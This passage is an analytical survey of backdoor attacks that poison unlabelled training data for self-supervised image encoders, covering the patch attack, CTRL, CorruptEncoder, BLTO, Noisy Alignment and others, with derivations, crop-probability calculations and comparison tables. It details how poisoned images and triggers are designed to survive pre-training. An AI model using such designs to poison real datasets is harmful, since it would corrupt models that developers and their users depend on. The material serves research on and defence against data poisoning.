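The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the trigger. A plus sign marks the second view, so $z^+$ is another view of $z$. Multiplying out the similarity of the two views gives

$$f(z)\cdot f(z^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

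The $(1-\alpha)^2$ term compares the dog with the dog, and the $\alpha^2$ term compares the trigger with the trigger. The bracket compares the dog in each view with the trigger in the other. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the dog and trigger terms can contribute at most 0.25 each. If the dog and trigger directions are at right angles, the bracket is zero and the similarity of the views is at most 0.5. To bring the similarity closer to 1, training has to turn the two directions towards each other.

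Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a triggered image of some other class. It rests on three assumptions besides the mixing formula:

- Two views of any training image have a similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.
- Cropping and recolouring do not change the representation of the trigger, so $f(r)\cdot f(r^+) = 1$.
- The encoder spreads images evenly over all directions, so that the representations of two unrelated images are at right angles on average.

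The dog and trigger terms together cannot exceed $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$, which equals $1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Since the total is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the bracketed term has to supply at least $2\alpha(1-\alpha)-\varepsilon$. Treating the two products in the bracket as equal and dividing by $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now let $\tilde z$ be an image of a cat with the trigger. Its representation is a mixture of cat and trigger. The cat contributes nothing on average to the similarity with a Rottweiler, and the trigger contributes $\alpha$ times the bound just found. The expected similarity is therefore

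$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde z)\cdot f(x)] \ge \alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$. It peaks at about 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.78$ and falls back to 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.9$. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.95, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. For comparison, a clean cat image would have an expected similarity of zero.

The derivation has a weakness because it treats $f(x)$, $f(r)$ and $f(z)$ as vectors of length one, but a mixture of two different vectors of length one is always shorter. For example, an equal mixture of two such vectors at right angles has length 0.71. The formula can therefore hold exactly only if the dog and the trigger already have the same representation, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Li and colleagues say only that the mixing holds approximately for some encoders.

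Contrastive methods such as MoCo v2 rescale vectors to length one before comparing them. Rescaling the mixture in the same way gives two identical half-and-half mixtures a similarity of 1 even when the dog and the trigger are at right angles, so the pull between these two vanishes. The pull returns if the two crops contain the dog and the trigger in different proportions. With $\alpha = 0.8$ in one view, $\alpha = 0.2$ in the other and the dog at right angles to the trigger, the rescaled similarity is only 0.47, and turning the dog and the trigger towards each other would raise it. Such differences in proportion should be common. Li and colleagues used crops covering 20% to 100% of the image, so a patch that covers 5% of the image takes up between 5% and 25% of any crop that contains all of it. This version of the argument is also consistent with the one-view control, because it applies only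 when the trigger is in both views, but no experiment has isolated pairs with different proportions.

### Measuring the entanglement

The best support for this account comes from measurements that do not depend on the proof. Li and colleagues define an entanglement ratio, the share of a triggered image's nearest neighbours that belong to the target class. They took 800 clean images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and made ten altered versions of each image, 80,000 in total. They added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all classes and computed the ratio for each, using the 100 nearest of the 80,000 representations. If the neighbours came equally from all classes, the ratio would be 10%.

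They repeated this for triggers of increasing strength, using the same strength in training and testing. They report that the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same course with a delay. They attribute the delay to the classifier assigning a whole region to the target class, so triggered images can move some way from the target images before they cross the boundary.

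The easy-detector account does not predict the decline for strong triggers. A stronger trigger is easier to detect, so it should make the backdoor stronger. It seems that once the trigger dominates both views, the encoder can match them by the trigger alone, without relating it to the dog. Triggered images then form a group of their own. When Li and colleagues kept the training trigger at its usual strength and made only the test trigger five times as strong, success rose from 36% to 99%. This suggests that the decline arises in pre-training and not simply because an overly strong trigger damages the test images.

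Li and colleagues' theorem gives only a minimum for the similarity, and that minimum can fall without the similarity falling. They take the theorem to predict the decline, but the evidence for the decline is the measurement.

They also placed the same kind of trigger in labelled data, where the attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there as the trigger got stronger. On a t-SNE map, the triggered images formed a cluster well apart from the target class, although the classifier gave both the same label. A supervised classifier can learn one label for two separate regions, but someone who poisons unlabelled images has to bring the triggered images close enough to the target class for a later classifier to treat them alike.

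### One crop with the trigger, the other with the object

Zhang and colleagues make a different kind of poisoned image by pasting the trigger and a cut-out object from the target class at separate places on an unrelated background. If one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger, the encoder has to give the object and the trigger similar representations to match the two crops. They calculate how often this happens and choose the layout that makes it most likely.

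Take a square crop with sides of length $s$ in a background of width $b_w$ and height $b_h$. Its upper left corner can lie anywhere in a rectangle that measures $b_w - s$ by $b_h - s$. The crop lies entirely inside an object of width $o_w$ and height $o_h$ if that corner falls in a smaller rectangle, measuring $o_w - s$ by $o_h - s$. The probability is the ratio of the two areas:

$$p_1(s) = \frac{(o_w - s)(o_h - s)}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

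The probability $p_2(s)$ that the other crop contains the whole trigger and no part of the object is a similar ratio. For a trigger with sides of length $l$, the upper left corner can lie in a square with sides of $s - l$, as long as the crop does not run into the object or the edge of the image. The two crops are independent, so the chance of getting both is $p_1(s)\,p_2(s)$. Averaging over crop sizes up to the largest possible size $S$ gives

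$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Suppose a 100 × 100 pixel object fills the left half of a 200 × 100 background, a 20 × 20 trigger sits in the middle of the right half, and the crops are 60 × 60. The left edge of a crop can be anywhere from 0 to 140. The crop lies inside the object if its left edge is between 0 and 40, and it contains the trigger without the object if its left edge is between 100 and 140. Each has a probability of 40/140, or 29%, so the chance that the first view lies inside the object and the second contains the trigger without the object is 8%. If the views can be in either order, the chance is 16%.

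Widening the background to 300 pixels, with the trigger in the middle of the free area, lowers the probability from 8% to 3%, because more crops miss both the object and the trigger. At 150 pixels, the probability is zero, because a crop of this size no longer fits beside the object. Zhang and colleagues averaged over crop sizes numerically and found that the best background width is about twice that of the object. In their experiments, the success rate also peaked at this width, and placing the trigger in the middle of the free area worked better than placing it at random.

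They also changed the cropping. Their standard attack, with MoCo v2 and a downstream task of 100 other ImageNet classes, had a success rate of 89.9%. Without random cropping, the success rate dropped to 2.0%, no higher than for a clean encoder. But clean accuracy also dropped, from 61.2% to 31.1%, so the encoder may have been too poor to learn the backdoor. Localized cropping is a better test because it takes the second crop from a slightly enlarged area around the first. The two views then tend to show the same part of the image, and rarely does one show only the object and the other only the trigger.

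| How far the area extends beyond the first crop | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |

The attack fails when the crops have to stay close together and recovers as they move apart, while accuracy changes by only about five points. This is good evidence that CorruptEncoder works as Zhang and colleagues describe.

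### Whether this contradicts the one-view control

Saha and colleagues found that pairs with the trigger in only one view hardly produce a backdoor, whereas CorruptEncoder depends on such pairs. This apparent conflict comes from a difference in what else the two views have in common.

| One view | Other view | How the encoder can match them |
|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler with the patch | Rottweiler with the patch | By the dog, the patch or both |
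| Rottweiler with the patch | Rottweiler without the patch | By the dog, ignoring the patch |
| Patch on an unrelated background | Rottweiler without the patch | By giving the patch and the dog similar representations |

In the one-view control, most pairs with the patch were probably like those in the middle row. CorruptEncoder is designed to produce pairs like those in the bottom row, where the views share no dog that the encoder could use instead. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of poisoned image. Stamped photographs may also occasionally produce a pair like those in the bottom row, when a tight crop contains the patch and some grass but little of the dog. This might account for the 29 additional false positives that remained in the control.

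In an experiment that supports this reading, Chen and colleagues changed the training to treat a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class as two views of one picture. The attack succeeded about as often as one in which the attacker adds an explicit backdoor term to the loss. An attacker who only supplies images could not make this change, which is also true of the one-view control, but the experiment shows that the link can form without the trigger in both views.

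Chen and colleagues also explain why it matters that the triggered image comes from another class. The representation of a panda with the trigger has a part of length $a$ in the direction of the target class and a remainder of length $b$ at right angles to it, which includes whatever identifies the panda. Its similarity to the target is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

This is 0.71 if $a$ and $b$ are equal, and 0.98 if $b$ shrinks to a fifth of $a$. Matching triggered pandas with Rottweilers increases $a$ and shrinks $b$, so the encoder learns to ignore the panda when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues observed this shrinking in the representations during training. Stamping the trigger on Rottweilers cannot have the same effect, because the training data then contains no pandas with the trigger.

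Localized cropping could help further distinguish the accounts. On stamped Rottweilers, it should produce more pairs in which both views show the patch. The patch attack should still work, or even grow stronger, if those pairs create the backdoor, but it should weaken if the backdoor depends on crops that show the dog and the patch in different proportions. Zhang and colleagues report results for this defence only against their own attacks.

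### Differences between pre-training methods

If matching views creates the link between trigger and class, methods that do not match views should resist the attack, as Saha and colleagues expected of Jigsaw and RotNet. With 1% of the labels, the patched images produced 58 false positives for a poisoned Jigsaw encoder and 47 for a clean one. The counts for RotNet were 63 and 49. With 10% of the labels, the poisoned encoders had slightly fewer false positives than the clean ones, whereas the same increase in labels strengthened the attack on all three view-matching methods.

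The encoders' weakness confounds the comparison. Even with 10% of the labels, their accuracy was only 35% to 41%. An encoder that hardly recognises Rottweilers has little to link the patch to. The low counts for Jigsaw and RotNet could therefore come from poor representations as well as the training task.

On patched images, with 10% of the labels, RotNet's accuracy was 34.6% for the clean encoder and 26.6% for the poisoned one. The poisoned encoder classified about 400 fewer of the 5,000 images correctly, a larger drop than MoCo v2's under the same conditions, but none of the extra errors went to the target class. The RotNet encoder had evidently learned something about the patch. One likely reason is that the patch's fixed arrangement of colours shows how far the image has been rotated. If so, RotNet learned to detect the patch because it helped with the task, but did not connect it with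 the class. In that case, an easy pattern that occurs on only one class is not enough to create a backdoor. Jigsaw showed no such loss, with 31.2% for the clean encoder and 30.5% for the poisoned one.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) is more competitive, with a clean accuracy of about 64%. Poisoning raised its average number of false positives from 13 to 82, a success rate of 1.7%. The counts ranged from 13 for the vacuum cleaner to 291 for the gas mask. Accuracy on patched images was about 55% with or without poisoning. Two other differences could explain this resistance. MAE used a ViT-B network instead of a ResNet-18, and Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder because it performed badly with a simple classifier on 1% of the labels. They note that fine-tuning on clean images may remove part of a backdoor, but leave the question open.

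The later PatchSearch study by Tejankar and colleagues allows a partial answer. Their direct comparison sets a poisoned MAE against a MoCo-v3 encoder that they had already defended, so it does not show which method is more vulnerable. But they also report an undefended MoCo-v3 encoder, which used the same ViT-B network, the same poisoning rate and the same share of labels:

| Poisoned encoder | Training on labelled images | Number of target classes | False positives on patched images |
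|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, Tejankar and colleagues | Linear classifier only | 10 | 1,709 |
| MoCo-v3, Tejankar and colleagues | Whole encoder fine-tuned | 10 | 686 |
| MAE, Tejankar and colleagues | Whole encoder fine-tuned | 4 | 98 |
| MAE, Saha and colleagues | Whole encoder fine-tuned | 10 | 82 |

Fine-tuning removed about 60% of MoCo-v3's false positives, so it probably accounts for some of MAE's resistance. However, the fine-tuned MoCo-v3 encoder still produced seven to eight times as many false positives as MAE. Both encoders used the same type of network, so the pre-training task is the most likely cause of this gap. Fine-tuning may also change an MAE encoder more than a MoCo-v3 encoder, because MAE depends more on fine-tuning. With 10% of the labels, MAE's false positives fell from 98 to 40.

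The view-matching methods have no stable order of vulnerability. The trigger and the dataset seem to matter at least as much as whether a method uses negatives, which might protect an encoder by pushing patched images apart. BYOL, which has no negatives, was much more vulnerable to the patch than MoCo v2, which has them. But when Li and colleagues used CTRL, SimCLR, which also has negatives, was the most vulnerable of three methods on CIFAR-10 and the least vulnerable on ImageNet-100.

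These explanations suggest that more recent methods may also tie the trigger to the class. DINO matches small crops of an image with large ones, so stamped images and CorruptEncoder's images should both be able to produce the necessary pairs. Joint-embedding predictive models, such as I-JEPA, predict the representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part. If the trigger is visible and the dog is hidden, the trigger helps with the prediction. This pairing resembles the ones that CorruptEncoder exploits. Both expectations are only inferences from the mechanism. Dai and colleagues name DINOv2 as a landmark of contrastive learning, but their 2026 comparison of attacks covers only SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam.

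## Poisoned images designed to work better

A pasted patch has three weaknesses. Random crops often miss it, so the encoder learns nothing about the trigger from many views of a poisoned image. Anyone who looks at the image can see the patch. The attacker also has to find several hundred photographs of the target class to paste it on. Since 2022, researchers have designed poisoned images that avoid one or two of these weaknesses. They usually report much higher success rates than the patch attack, but several designs have done worse when other groups tested them.

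### A trigger that covers the whole image

Li and colleagues designed the faint repeating pattern of their attack, CTRL, to survive cropping. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with broad waves making up smooth areas and fine waves making up edges and texture. The discrete cosine transform calculates the strength of each wave. CTRL strengthens a few of them and turns the result back into an image. Because these waves run across the entire picture, every crop contains a piece of the trigger. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses the term "symmetric alignment" for attacks like this, in which the trigger survives in both views.

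To hide the pattern, Li and colleagues leave the brightness of the image alone and change only its colours, since people notice small changes of colour less. They had to magnify the pattern 20 times to make it evident in a figure. However, the attack still needs many pictures of the target class. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set, which in ImageNet-100 is about as many pictures as a whole class contains. Their success rates were:

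| Dataset | Image size in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 64 × 64 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

The success rate of at least 99% in the paper's abstract is for CIFAR-10 and requires a trigger five times as strong in the test images as in the poisoned ones. The rates in the table were measured with a test trigger twice as strong as the training trigger. An attacker can strengthen the test trigger without changing the training images, but a stronger trigger is easier to see in the image that the classifier receives. When the trigger was equally strong in training and testing, the success rate was 36% in one experiment and 67.3% in another that seems to have used the same settings, so single runs can differ a good deal.

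CTRL's success also depends on the victim's choice of network. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85.3% of the time on a ResNet-18, but only 54.8% on a SqueezeNet and 38.3% on a ShuffleNet-V2, two smaller networks. The 47-point drop from ResNet-18 to ShuffleNet-V2 is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of the attack as insensitive to the encoder.

They also varied which pictures of the target class they poisoned. In the same set-up, random choice gave 85.3%, the most typical pictures gave 57.1%, and a selection covering the variety within the class gave 31.2%. With BYOL on CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with random choice at 42.3%, typical pictures at 54.7% and the varied selection at 64.7%. An attacker who does not know the victim's method therefore has no obvious way to improve on random choice.

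CTRL's most serious limitation is that it works poorly when training images are blurred. Li and colleagues made their views with crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey, but left out blurring, which SimCLR's original recipe and MoCo v2 both include. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which wipes out fine repeating patterns. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding blur to a victim's training on ImageNet-100 reduced CTRL's success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%. Chen and colleagues measured at most 4.7% on ImageNet-100 with blur. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, they measured 22.0% with blur and 81.1% without it. CTRL therefore mainly threatens developers who do not blur their training images.

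A few months before CTRL, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar trigger in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*. It may cope better with blur because they chose frequencies that survive common image filters. They set each frequency to a fixed strength instead of raising it by a fixed amount, so the added pattern differs from image to image. They report success rates above 90% for SimCLR and MoCo v2 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by about 2%.

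Their trigger is less faint than the title suggests. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images average 24.1 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely an altered image matches the original. That corresponds to a typical change of about 16 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Images built around the random crop

CorruptEncoder uses a visible patch as its trigger and exploits cropping. Its poisoned images place a cut-out object and the trigger apart on an unrelated background, so that one crop often shows the object and the other the trigger. The attack also needs few pictures of the target class. Zhang and colleagues cut the objects out of three such pictures and combined them with many photographs of places to make 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set.

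The researchers cut the objects out because the same three backgrounds would otherwise keep appearing, and the encoder might link the trigger to the grass behind a dog instead of to the dog. They suspect this happens in PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that combines whole pictures. In their tests, PoisonedEncoder reached 61.0% for the komondor, a dog breed, but only 7.3% for the Rottweiler, while CorruptEncoder reached 99.4% and 90.6%.

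Zhang and colleagues pre-trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo v2 and built classifiers for four tasks. The table gives attack success rates for one target class per task, averaged over three runs.

| Downstream task | Patch attack | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 classes | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
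| Breeds of cats and dogs | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 18% | 44.4% | 89% |

According to the abstract, CorruptEncoder achieves an attack success rate of more than 90% with three reference images, but it exceeds 90% on only one of these four tasks. For the 100 other ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues tested three more targets, and the four results range from 84.3% to 99.4% and average 91%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the clean encoder's on every task.

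The attack carries over to new tasks because the poisoned images themselves contain the target object. Zhang and colleagues also took the three reference images from the downstream task's test set, which helped a little. Photographs that a real attacker finds elsewhere may resemble the downstream classifier's data less closely.

The attack can fail even when the encoder links the trigger to the object, because the trigger may also pull the object's representation away from the rest of its class, so that the classifier no longer recognises the object. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, counters this with some images that join a reference picture to another picture of the same class, which keeps the object's representation near its class. With five extra pictures and the same total of 650 poisoned images, the attack's success rate on the 100 other ImageNet classes rose from 89.9% to 97.8%.

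In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the idea of composing images with an attack called Noisy Alignment. Each poisoned image consists of two whole photographs side by side, one of the target class and one of something else with the trigger on it. When one crop falls in each half, the encoder is trained to match, say, a triggered panda with a Rottweiler, which teaches it to ignore the panda. CorruptEncoder lacks such pairs because it places the trigger on a background rather than on an object of another class.

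At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment succeeded in 84.8% of cases with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR. It can also plant several backdoors at once. With four target classes, each with its own trigger and poisoned images, it succeeded in 92.7% of cases with SimSiam. The attack needs more photographs than CorruptEncoder, about 650 of the target class and as many of other things.

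Both attacks produce odd-looking pictures that anyone checking the data would notice, such as a dog pasted onto a street next to a coloured square, or two unrelated photographs in one frame. The attacker relies on nobody checking, and Chen and colleagues note that developers often train on scraped collections without manual review.

### Triggers optimised to survive training

The designers of CTRL and CorruptEncoder worked out by reasoning what kind of poisoned image should survive pre-training. Sun and colleagues instead let an optimisation procedure find the trigger. In their attack, BLTO, the attacker rehearses the victim's training on a substitute encoder. A second network, the generator, adds a faint disturbance to images, and the attacker adjusts it so that disturbed images of any class end up close to the target class. If $g$ is the generator, $x$ an arbitrary image, $x_t$ an image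 of the target class, and $v$ and $v'$ the random changes that make two views, the attacker looks for the $g$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\big(v(g(x))\big)\cdot f\big(v'(x_t)\big)\right]$$

The generator $g$ is hard to optimize because the encoder $f$ also depends on it, since $f$ is pre-trained on a dataset containing the poisoned images $g(x_t)$. This makes the problem bi-level. The inner level trains the substitute encoder on the current poisoned images, and the outer level improves the generator against that encoder. A disturbance that blur or cropping would destroy does poorly in this simulated pre-training, so the procedure moves away from it.

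Sun and colleagues also suggest that a fixed pattern works badly because view-matching methods have to keep different images apart, including poisoned ones, which weakens whatever the trigger gives them in common. The generator produces a different pattern for each image, so training has less of a shared pattern to weaken. In SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, the views of BLTO's poisoned images matched each other better than those of the patch attack and CTRL, and different poisoned images stayed closer together.

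The attacker needs images of the target class, a dataset for the rehearsal and the computing power to train encoders, but does not need to know the victim's method or network. Sun and colleagues limited the disturbance to 8 steps per pixel value out of 255 and poisoned 1% of the training set. With one target class per dataset and a rehearsal that used SimSiam, they obtained these success rates:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
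|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time on ImageNet-100 when blur was added to the victim's training. Its success rate ranged from 86.8% to 93.4% across eight networks on CIFAR-10, whereas CTRL's had varied widely between networks. When only 1% of the victim's images came from CIFAR-10 and the rest from CIFAR-100, the attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time.

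A later test casts doubt on how much of BLTO's success comes from poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, BLTO's triggers sent 80% to 90% of images to the target class even when the encoder had learned from clean data. Subtracting the clean encoder's rate to isolate the effect of the poisoning lowered the attack's success rate from about 99% to between 9% and 18%, depending on the method. On ImageNet-100, where the triggers worked less often on clean encoders, the same subtraction lowered the range from 31.6% to 77.6% down to 23.1% to 47.1%.

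A trigger that makes even a clean encoder mistake a cat for a truck is an adversarial example rather than a backdoor. It exploits errors that any trained network makes, so removing every poisoned image from the training set would not stop it.

Sun and colleagues report rates of about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, which seems to contradict this. Those rates equal the share of test images that belong to the target class, so a good classifier would produce them on images without a trigger. Either Sun and colleagues tested the clean encoders on such images, or their generators behaved very differently from the ones Chen and colleagues used.

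### Why ordinary invisible triggers fail

Research on labelled data had already produced many triggers that people cannot see, including slight warping of the image and colour filters like those in photo apps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, tried three of them on self-supervised encoders. All three were much less effective than they are on supervised classifiers, where they work well. This was true even though the test gave the attacker control of the training, a far stronger position than contributing pictures.

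Their explanation is that these triggers resemble the random changes that produce the views. An encoder learns to give an image the same representation after recolouring, so it also learns to ignore a trigger that amounts to a recolouring. This can be proved in the ideal case, where the encoder represents an image identically after every change in a certain set and the trigger is one of those changes. The triggered image then has the same representation as the clean one, so no classifier built on the encoder can separate them.

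Real encoders only approximate this, but they also tend to ignore small changes similar to the ones in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell warped images from ordinary SimCLR views, but it performed poorly. The two groups largely overlapped on a t-SNE map.

This may also help explain why CTRL fails under blur. Blurring removes the pattern from many training views and probably also trains the encoder to ignore such fine detail. This suggests that invisible triggers are hard to design, because they must be too faint for people to notice yet unlike any change the encoder has learned to ignore.

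Zhang, Wang and colleagues resolve the dilemma by optimising a trigger to differ from the training views in hue, saturation and lightness while staying close to the original picture. Their attack, INACTIVE, succeeds in 99.09% of cases on average, and its trigger changes pixel values by only about 2 steps out of 255. However, it modifies a finished encoder, so this result is little guide to how well poisoned photographs would work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare it with success rates of 61.9% for CTRL and 84.6% for BLTO, two attacks in which the attacker only supplies images. Each rate is the lowest of three CIFAR-10 results, one per pre-training method, in the main comparison by that attack's own designers. *DSBA*, which generates a separate hidden trigger for each image, also works only when the victim downloads an encoder from the attacker.

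### Choosing pictures without labels

Every attack so far requires the attacker to know which pictures show the target class. That is easy with dogs but not with specialised images. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) imagine an attacker who offers for download an unofficial copy of a large unlabelled dataset such as CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. The attacker can alter any picture in the copy but lacks the expertise to say what it shows.

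Stamping pictures at random is inefficient, as the untargeted patch attack showed, so the attacker has to find a group of pictures that probably belong together. Wang and colleagues run the pictures through an existing pre-trained encoder and use K-means, a standard algorithm, to group nearby representations into clusters. They stamp pictures from the smallest cluster that is large enough, since small clusters tend to be purer.

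On CIFAR-10, a random selection takes only 10% of its images from any one class. K-means clusters were usually much purer, and in one good run 86.9% of the images came from a single class. But K-means starts from random positions and can produce poor clusters. Another run reached 45.5%, and the worst were only near 20%.

Their second method avoids this randomness. Suppose the attacker can stamp $M$ pictures. For each picture $x$, the method takes the set $P_x$ of its $M$ nearest neighbours and the set $N_x$ of the $M$ most similar pictures outside that group, and computes

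$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{y\in P_x} f(x)\cdot f(y) - \sum_{z\in N_x} f(x)\cdot f(z)$$

The attacker stamps the group with the highest score. A group scores highly when its central picture's similarity to others drops sharply after the first $M$ neighbours. With $M = 500$, a group with an average similarity of 0.8 inside and 0.5 just outside scores 150. A tighter group with 0.9 inside and 0.85 just outside scores only 25. The second group is probably part of a larger crowd of similar pictures, so stamping it would leave many near-identical pictures without the trigger.

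Wang and colleagues derive the score from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They treat the presence of the trigger, $S$, as a new feature of the dataset and try to select the images to stamp so that its mutual information with the image, $I(X;S)$, is as high as possible. The exact value cannot guide this selection, because once the attacker has decided which images to stamp, the image determines $S$ completely. $I(X;S)$ then equals the entropy of $S$, which depends only on how many images carry the trigger. At a rate of 1%, it is about 0.08 bits for every possible selection. The information that guides the selection comes from the encoder's similarities, which Wang and colleagues introduce when they approximate $I(X;S)$.

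The experiments matter more than the derivation. Both selection methods far outperform random stamping on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, across several pre-training methods. However, the attack aims only to make the classifier fail when the trigger is present, so the attacker doesn't choose which class receives most of the triggered images and learns it only afterwards. To make up for the missing labels, the scenario also gives the attacker the entire dataset and a good encoder. Someone who posts pictures on the web would not necessarily have either.

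### Attacking a model that forms its own groups

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) extended poisoning to models that never receive labels. A contrastive clustering model learns representations of images and sorts the images into groups. It is trained to give two views of an image similar representations and to put both views in the same group.

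The attack, HBDCC, stamps a small share of the training images with a trigger that survives the random changes. Matching the views links the trigger to a region of the encoder's output, much as in the attacks on classifiers. The second aim strengthens this link by rewarding the model for putting both triggered views in one group. At test time, the attacker places a trigger on an image that does not belong with it, and the model assigns the image to the wrong group. Zhou and colleagues use "hidden" to mean that the model behaves normally on clean images, and they do not claim that the trigger is invisible to people.

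The poisoned model makes the final decision itself, with no later classifier. Without classes, there is no attack success rate in the usual sense, so Zhou and colleagues measure how much the quality of the grouping declines. They tested several clustering models on STL-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet, one with ten classes and one of dogs. The trigger made the grouping substantially worse, though the extent depended on the dataset. They describe clean performance as high enough to avoid immediate suspicion, a weaker claim than the near-identical accuracy reported for other attacks.

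### Which success rates can be compared

The next table covers attacks that work by supplying images and aim at a chosen target class. None of these attackers knows the victim's network or training settings, so the knowledge column lists what they need instead. Ranges show results across the pre-training methods that the group tested. Image sizes marked "probably" are inferred from the patch size or the clean accuracy, which was 66% to 80% in those tests but only about 40% to 46% when Li and colleagues shrank the images.

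| Tested by | Attack | Dataset | Image size in pixels | Poisoning rate | What the attacker needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Patch | ImageNet-100 | 64 × 64 | 1% | Many target-class images | 5.5–10.2% |
| Li and colleagues | CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 64 × 64 | 1% | Many target-class images | 20.4–39.2% |
| Li and colleagues | CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 1% | Many target-class images | 61.9–85.3% |
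| Zhang and colleagues | Patch | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | 650 target-class images | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | 3 target objects, backgrounds | 96.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | CTRL | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 1% | Many target-class images | 35.6–46.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | BLTO | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 1% | Target-class images, rehearsal training | 96.5–99.8% |
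| Sun and colleagues | BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 1% | Target-class images, rehearsal training | 84.6–94.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Patch | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | 650 target-class images | 33.9–70.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | CTRL | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | 650 target-class images | 0.1–4.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | CorruptEncoder+ | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | A few target-class images, backgrounds | 20.4–55.1% |
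| Chen and colleagues | BLTO | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | Target-class images, rehearsal training | 31.6–77.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | Probably 224 × 224 | 0.5% | 650 target-class and 650 other images | 64.8–97.1% |

Rows for the same dataset from the same group are comparable. The five rows from Chen and colleagues are the most useful because they cover five attacks tested in the same set-up with four pre-training methods. Noisy Alignment has the highest success rate with three of the four methods. With BYOL, BLTO reaches 77.6% and Noisy Alignment 71.4%, but 30.5 points of BLTO's figure come from errors that a clean encoder also makes. The success rates don't account for how many images the attacker has to collect, which differs among the five attacks.

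Rows from different groups are not comparable, even when the dataset, rate and method are the same. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 at a rate of 0.5%, the patch attack succeeded in 9.3% of cases in the original study, 5.5% for Zhang and colleagues and 50.9% for Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues probably trained their classifiers on more labelled images than the 1% used in the original study, since their clean accuracy was 68% instead of 50%. More labels strengthen the attack, but that cannot explain Zhang and colleagues' 5.5%, because their clean accuracy was 69%. They tested a single target class, and results for single classes vary widely.

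Chen and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on the same patched images with their correct labels. The attack's success rate was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods, but 80.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than for all four. Training without labels therefore does not consistently make this kind of poison weaker or stronger.

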